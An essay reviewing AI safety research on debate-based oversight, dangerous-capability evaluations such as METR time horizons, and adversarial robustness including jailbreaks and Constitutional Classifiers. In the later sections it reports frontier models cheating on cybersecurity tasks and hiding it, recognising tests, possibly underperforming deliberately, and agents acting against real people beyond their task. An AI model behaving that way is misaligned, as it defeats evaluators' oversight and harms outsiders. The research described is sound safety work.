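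CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". It sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with it reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as it did alone.

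### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when he doesn't. They ran debates between people, many about physics problems, and fixed several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. They could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both sides know contain an error, although neither knows where it is.

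A simplified version of their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges, and says that neither contains that factor. One of these two statements is false, but an honest opponent would have to find the factor to know which. If the opponent picks a range at random, and the debate keeps splitting the chosen range in the same way, it will almost certainly end on a true statement.

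Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps, so the judge cannot reject every such argument. They concluded that people could trust a debate only if the debaters had enough computing power to check the argument themselves, a far weaker guarantee than the PSPACE result.

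One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proved that the honest side can then win with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI system may be impossibly long in a form that people can check.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the debate short by changing what Bob has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set these rules:

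1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, he could give each of Alice's two statements a probability of about one half. To show that either figure was wrong, Alice would have to know which range contained the factor, and she doesn't. Bob can win on average with computing power similar to Alice's.

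The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only with an argument that is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of which must be true, is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. Many mathematical proofs have this structure. It is not known how many of the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments, so it is unclear whether debate would be useful in practice, even though the protocol limits the damage from obfuscation. An early version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

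### Recent results

Debate was originally meant for training models, but until recently most experiments tested whether it helped a judge choose an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the original purpose. It reports that debate lets a weak judge give more accurate rewards for a stronger model's answers. More accurate rewards should improve training, but a model that trains on them for a long time may learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

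The same paper summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and model grows. They used four games, including debate, the social deduction game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given skill gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger. Games have clear winners, so these rates may not apply to open-ended work.

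The results matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case based on debate would have to show that the judge is reliable, that training produced honest debaters, and that the model stays honest when nobody is judging it. The theorems describe what happens if training succeeds, so they cannot supply the rest of the argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead offers formal guarantees for a method of overseeing AI agents in use.

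Two reviews from autumn 2026 show that little is settled. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in commercial use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Unreported use is possible, since companies do not publish everything about their training.

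Critic models have spread further. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* said the company was beginning to add models like CriticGPT to its RLHF process. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described an automated code reviewer that OpenAI had deployed. In a talk with the same title (2025), Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that it reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. That figure measures how useful developers find the comments, not how many serious bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer and the code generator are also part of the same model, so they may share some blind spots.

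Whether this counts as uptake depends on the definition. Trębacz presents the code reviewer as scalable oversight, and it does help people check more work than they could alone. But it checks finished code, whereas the 2018 proposals were methods for training models.

### Three explanations for the delay

The weakness of early models explains the first few years well. Researchers in 2018 had to use digits and artificial problems, and the book experiment needed GPT-3. Even in 2023, debate helped judges when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did, according to Kenton's summary of work by Michael and colleagues. A year later, Khan's team got good results with a newer version of GPT-4 that chose the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument.

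Weak models are only part of the explanation, though. Researchers could already study debates between people in 2018, and such debates exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Parrish's null results also came from arguments written by people. Since 2024, models have been good enough for far more experiments than researchers have published.

Measurement has been a more lasting problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to judge performance on the tasks that need scalable oversight. Researchers get around this by creating an artificial gap between judge and model on a task with known answers. They have hidden the text from the judge, used a small model as the supervisor and inserted bugs into code. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people using an unreliable chatbot did substantially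 better than they or the chatbot did alone. But results from one kind of gap may not apply to another. In Kenton's study, the advantage of debate over unaided judges shrank or disappeared on tasks without hidden text.

The history of critics supports this explanation. Researchers could measure critics by whether they found deliberately inserted bugs, and OpenAI went from publishing CriticGPT to reviewing all its internal code with AI in about 17 months. Debate has no such measure outside artificial tests, and it has gone eight years without documented use in production. But code review is also easier to sell, so measurement may not be the main reason for the difference.

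The remaining explanation is that companies didn't need anything better. Burns and colleagues describe RLHF as very effective when people can tell good behaviour from bad, and for ordinary chatbot answers they usually could. Automatic tests also gave developers an easy way to check much of their models' mathematics and code. A debate requires several model outputs and a judgement for each answer, so a company would want a clear benefit before paying for it. OpenAI introduced its code reviewer when models were producing more code than people could carefully check, which fits this explanation. Yet CriticGPT found errors in "flawless" training data, which shows that human feedback, though good enough to sell products, had been less accurate than it seemed.

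A simpler possibility is that debate and amplification do not yet work well enough. The evidence for this includes the null results, the failure to improve book summaries by training on every level, and the small gains on Kenton's reasoning tasks. Lack of interest is a less likely cause, since Bowman described debate between AI systems, moderated by people, as his group's main approach in this area in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. On present evidence, weak models probably explain most of the delay until about 2023, and the lack of a proven advantage over cheaper methods probably explains most of it since.

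### Maturity on the four measures

Headcount is hard to estimate because much of the work has been done by teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published headcounts mostly sort people by organisation. The best-known papers come from a small group of researchers. Christiano co-wrote the debate and amplification proposals, the book-summary paper and the account of obfuscated arguments. Bowman worked on both of Parrish's studies and on Khan's, and Jan Leike worked on book summaries, weak-to-strong generalisation and CriticGPT. A list of famous papers exaggerates this overlap, but the subfield seems to depend more on a few people than interpretability does.

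Scalable oversight has produced a moderate amount of research, although counts of conference papers leave out some of its most influential work, such as the account of obfuscated arguments, which appeared only online.

Shared methods have improved since 2022. Several groups have compared debate with consultancy on the same reading-comprehension questions, and Kenton and colleagues based most of their set-up on that of Khan and colleagues. This makes results easier to compare, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A method can outperform it and still be no better than letting the judge answer without help. The subfield has no common test for the most important case, in which a model knows more than any available judge and nobody can look up the answer.

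Uptake is the most uneven part of the subfield's progress. Models that criticise answers went from early research in 2022 to routine use at OpenAI in about three years. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling have influenced that work, but after eight years none of them has a documented use in training a frontier model.

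## Dangerous-capability evaluation

Dangerous-capability evaluation spread much faster than scalable oversight. It went from its first prominent outside test to a legal requirement in about three years. Companies and governments adopted it while evaluators were still changing their methods, so its use has grown much faster than the science behind it.

### From an outside test to a legal duty

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers without human help, and found that it could not. The result was preliminary because the team did not have the final version and had not trained the model further on such tasks. The team later became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research).

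In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities made the general case for these evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished the harm a model could do from its tendency to do it, and wanted evaluation results to influence which models companies train and release. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities included cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it.

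Institutions followed quickly:

| Date | Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a framework that ties safeguards to test results; OpenAI follows in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024 | Companies still set most of their own thresholds and can revise them |
| November 2023 | The UK founds what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after a pause |
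| May 2024 | Sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks | The promise is voluntary and carries no penalty |
| August 2025 | The EU's AI Act begins to require evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | Under the Act's timetable, fines became possible in August 2026 |
| January 2026 | California begins to require large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Developers choose the tests |

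Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests systems before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards.

Evaluation probably spread this fast because it is easy to adopt. A company can test a finished model without changing how it trains the next one, and a government can require a test without knowing how to make a model safe. ChatGPT had also made AI a political issue a few months before GPT-4 appeared.

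The laws are much less specific about what counts as a good test. The EU requires standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but few such protocols exist. California's law requires each developer to describe its thresholds but lets the developer set them.

### How an evaluation works

Most evaluations follow roughly the same steps, though not every evaluator carries out all of them:

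1. Evaluators describe who might cause harm and how. This is the threat model. One example is a criminal with little training who uses a model to break into a company's network.
2. They choose tasks that the criminal would need the model to do, and decide how to score them.
3. Skilled people attempt the same tasks, which gives a human baseline for judging the model's results.
4. The evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They might give it software tools, more time or better instructions.
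5. They compare the result with a threshold, ideally one that the developer set before the test.
6. The developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Elicitation matters most when a model fails a dangerous task, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools and a more patient criminal might do better. A model that completes the task has already shown that it can do it.

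Developers sometimes have to choose safeguards without clear test results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Its tests had not shown that the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement in the subfield is of how well models work alone on software tasks. This general ability is not dangerous in itself, but a model that cannot finish long tasks unaided is unlikely to carry out a long, complicated attack unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score with a plain meaning, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

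"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks. The shortest takes a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. People with relevant skills made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

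Each model then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The other unknown, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the observed results, with less weight on each task in a large group of similar ones.

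OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio for o3 was five, β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms) and the curve predicts these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

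A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

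Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the horizon rose from two seconds to 110 minutes, doubling about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in that trend than in any one model's horizon. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon but has much less effect on the trend.

### Shared software

For several years each group wrote its own software for running tests. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit that divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. A laboratory can replace one part and keep the others, so it can run another group's tasks on a new model without rebuilding the test.

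METR moved its time-horizon evaluations to Inspect in January 2026, according to PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its own evaluations, a month after agreeing to share findings and work on best practices with its Australian counterpart. METR is a leading evaluator, so its decision to replace its own system with someone else's is good evidence of shared methods. Shared software doesn't ensure good tests, however, because two groups can use Inspect to run the same badly designed test.

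### Fifty-five papers

The data from the three main machine learning conferences include 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation and 657 on interpretability. Yet the EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and no comparable law requires anyone to explain how a model computes its answers.

METR's work shows how the gap arises. METR described its method in one paper, then published results for more than 20 models between April 2025 and May 2026. Each measurement now involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one or two weeks, including time for people to check suspicious results. Conference reviewers look for new methods, but regulators and safety teams need repeated measurements with the same method. Evaluators also have reasons to keep material private. A published task may end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge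 could help someone build a weapon.

Paper counts are a poor measure of maturity for a subfield that produces measurements. They also predict uptake poorly. Scalable oversight has three times as many papers as dangerous-capability evaluation in the same data and far less uptake. Three subfields are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that the one with the most papers is the most mature.

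Fewer papers also mean less outside scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement of the evidence they cannot see.

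### Models that outgrow the tests

A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, so estimating it requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, a wide range of horizons fits the data about equally well.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

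*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from the same period. METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. It would be about as capable as the previous version, whose horizon was about five hours, if the low end were right, and able to do more than a week's work if the high end were.

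The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, which METR did in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But longer tasks take much more human time to calibrate. A month-long task takes each person who attempts it 167 working hours. With four attempts per task, which is typical for METR, four such tasks would need more human time than all 170 of the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the update, also describes those capabilities as harder to measure in the rest of its title.

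A saturated test can still justify caution, as it did with Claude Opus 4, because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability can treat the model as having reached the threshold. After that, the test does little to help decide how much more protection the next model needs.

### From a score to a real risk

Even a precise score may poorly predict what a model can do outside the test. Kwa and colleagues tested models on some of METR's own programming tasks. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict. A task rated at two hours may therefore take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on cleaner tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both.

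Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

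Another reanalysis supports METR's original view that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if the human task times were off by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A framework with a fixed threshold depends on the horizons, so it relies on the less reliable measure.

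The gap is widest for work that a computer cannot mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models came closer than those of a year before. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on a different index, but this probably explains only part of such large gaps.

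METR replies that it never offered the horizon as a measure of whole jobs. It warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that horizons differ greatly between subjects. For safety, overestimating a model's ability is also usually less harmful than underestimating it. Some dangerous work resembles the tests more than office work does. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, so scores on clean, checkable tasks may be more informative about hacking than about research. They are much less informative about biological attacks, which also require materials and laboratory skill.

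### Too late and too little time

Many evaluations take place in the last weeks before release, when a company is eager to launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. METR's time horizon measurement alone takes at least one or two weeks, and a full evaluation would cover several other dangers.

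Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks more testing time before release would not solve the main problem, which is that the company has already built the model by then, and employees may be using it or someone may steal it. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that companies should assess their existing models before a large training run, forecast how close the next model will come to a threshold, and check again partway through training. Barnes even suggests that delaying a release for tests could do harm, because outside experts cannot raise the alarm about a model they have never seen. A company can withdraw a released model from its own service, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

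Some evaluation practice has moved beyond testing products about to launch. In October 2026, METR examined research inside Anthropic. The same month, AISI published technical guidance on gaps in testing during training and evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). But METR depended on Anthropic's permission, and AISI's guidance is not binding.

### Cheating and test recognition

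A model's score can be too low or too high. It can be too high because the model cheated, for example by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. METR uses software to search its runs for cheating and then has several people review the suspicious ones, which is one reason an evaluation takes weeks.

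Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. Barnes described a model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities, works out that a high score would cause trouble and deliberately does a mediocre job. Barnes did not think this was likely at the time, but was concerned that the evaluation would give the same result for a harmless model as for a dangerous one that was holding back.

Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes testing in which a new model usually considered the possibility that it was in a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual.

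A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem for dangerous-capability evaluation than for tests of what a model would choose to do. In a test of behaviour, a model that acts well because it suspects a test makes the result unreliable. In a test of capability, it would have to hide an ability, and evaluators can make that harder by training the model further on similar tasks, which rewards it for doing its best. Recognition still weakens any reassuring score that evaluators obtained by simply asking the model to try.

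Developers can also rely less on tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour. This helps if the monitoring works, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

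More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can also be more dangerous. In a cybersecurity evaluation it reported in August 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them. The restrictions protect outsiders, but some also make the tests less realistic.

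## Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is the oldest of the four subfields and has the most advanced shared methods. Its researchers agree on a test problem, a standard attack and a public leaderboard. They have written thousands of papers, but the test problem, sorting small images into ten categories after an attacker has altered them, is still unsolved.

### Small changes, wrong answers

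In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer. They succeeded with every image and every network they tried, and people could hardly see the changes. The network classified every picture in one altered set as an ostrich. The researchers called such images adversarial examples.

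Random noise has a much weaker effect. A network still got about half of the handwritten digits right when they were so noisy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the subtly altered digits right. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Some even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run.

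*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to their largely linear behaviour. To a first approximation, a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker nudges each number in the direction that raises the total, 3,072 tiny effects add up, whereas random nudges mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, the attacker's nudges move the total about 55 times as far as random ones typically would (roughly the square root of 3,072). The linear explanation also led to a method of making adversarial examples that was fast enough for researchers to use them in training.

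### Training against the worst case

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues expressed the aim of this adversarial training in one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker adds a change, δ, from a permitted set, S. The loss, L, is larger when the network's answer is worse, and E is the average over all images. The inner part of the formula describes an attacker who chooses the change to each image that makes the loss largest, and the outer part describes a developer who chooses the weights that keep the resulting average loss as small as possible. In the usual test, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and the attacker can alter it by at most 8.

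Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. For each training image, they typically improve the attack in ten small steps and then train the network on the result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each round of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. A theorem about smooth functions shows that training on the worst case reduces the quantity in the formula. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, so Madry's team relied on experiments to show that the method works.

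### Defences that failed their retests

Other researchers proposed defences that needed less computation or seemed stronger, and usually tested them with existing attacks. But a defence can block a familiar attack and leave the network just as easy to fool with a different one. In 2018, and again in 2020, researchers retested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence, and many of the defences failed. By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

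The failures led to stricter testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, set out principles for rigorous tests. It also argued for running them even where nobody expects an attack, because they measure a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. An attacker can often make a system that outperforms people do no better than random guessing.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard uses the lower score. Five of the published defences on RobustBench keep less than 10% accuracy under attack, including one that scored 0.00%, the same as a model with no defence. Three of the five appeared at leading conferences.

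The standard attack can also miss weaknesses. In June 2024, an addition called MeanSparse appeared to raise the best model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack then reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. An older model's score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with the same addition, then fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. The leaderboard ranks both models by their lower scores, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the best result.

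### From 44% to 74%

The most widely used test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows some of the main advances in accuracy under attack:

| Publication | Accuracy under attack | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | Madry's adversarial training |
| Mid-2019 | 53.08% | A loss that balances ordinary and attacked images |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
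| October 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network and extra images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al.) appeared in June 2017. The best accuracy under attack rose by 22 percentage points between then and October 2020, and by 8 points in the next three and a half years. In April 2026 the top entry was still the one from 2024. An attacker can make that model misclassify more than a quarter of the test images by changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

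Robust models are also worse at classifying unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with models trained in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%, so the robust ones made about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the gap is because the best ordinary models have better designs. Comparing each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design narrowed the average gap from 12.0 points to 7.6. Even so, a company that does not expect attacks has little reason to accept that many extra errors, which limits uptake.

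Bartoldson's team, which set the 73.71% record, investigated whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the problem. For training images of perfect quality, they fitted this formula to the results of their own training runs:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, the error that remains at any scale. The fitted value of E corresponded to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is up to a billion times more than the paper's best model needed.

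To find out why the ceiling was below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their model. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. With the invalid images removed, the model's accuracy was 79.49% and human accuracy was 96.46%.

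Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they misclassified at least a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some of their errors came from pictures that were hard to begin with. The study still gives good reason to think the benchmark overstates the problem. Researchers had competed on it for years before anyone measured how well people did on the images that fooled the best model. But the model was also well behind the people on valid images, so a flawed benchmark explains only part of the slow progress.

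### Harder problems in language models

Many robustness researchers now study jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this research is not making progress because the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure than the earlier problem of adversarial images.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and the change to the image stays within a set limit. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a non-expert may not know whether dangerous instructions would work. The attacker's input also has no natural limit. An altered picture of a cat has to remain a picture of a cat, but a chatbot should refuse to help build a weapon whatever the user types.

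The worst-case attack is also harder to find for text than for images. An attacker can adjust an image's colours gradually, and software does this better than people. Text is made of separate units that cannot change gradually, and Rando and colleagues reported that people still found stronger text attacks than software did. Adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically, so chatbot developers mostly train against attacks they already know about.

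Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the harmful answers that the filter misses are also missed by the judge. A chatbot that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

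Retests have again found that several defences, this time for language models, were weaker than their developers had reported, including methods meant to keep a model safe after an attacker retrains it. There is no equivalent of AutoAttack for settling such disputes. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science study narrow, precisely defined problems, as earlier work on images did. They also mention a more hopeful interpretation, in which progress looks slower only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones.

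### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has the best-documented attempt to defend a commercial chatbot without solving the underlying problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, which are models separate from the chatbot. One checks the user's request, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it is written and can stop the answer partway through. To train them, developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow help with school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on these.

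The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the harmful questions in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed, correct answers, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous than a universal one.

An early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, who could win up to $15,000. None of them found a single strategy that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

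Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved system, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to defeat than a real product would be, because entrants could see whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

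In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three successors. The first, an "exchange" classifier, reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguised answers easier to spot. The second uses a classifier that needs little compute to screen all conversations and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The third replaces the screening classifier with a linear probe, the simple tool that outperformed autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. A probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations that the chatbot has already calculated.

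| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

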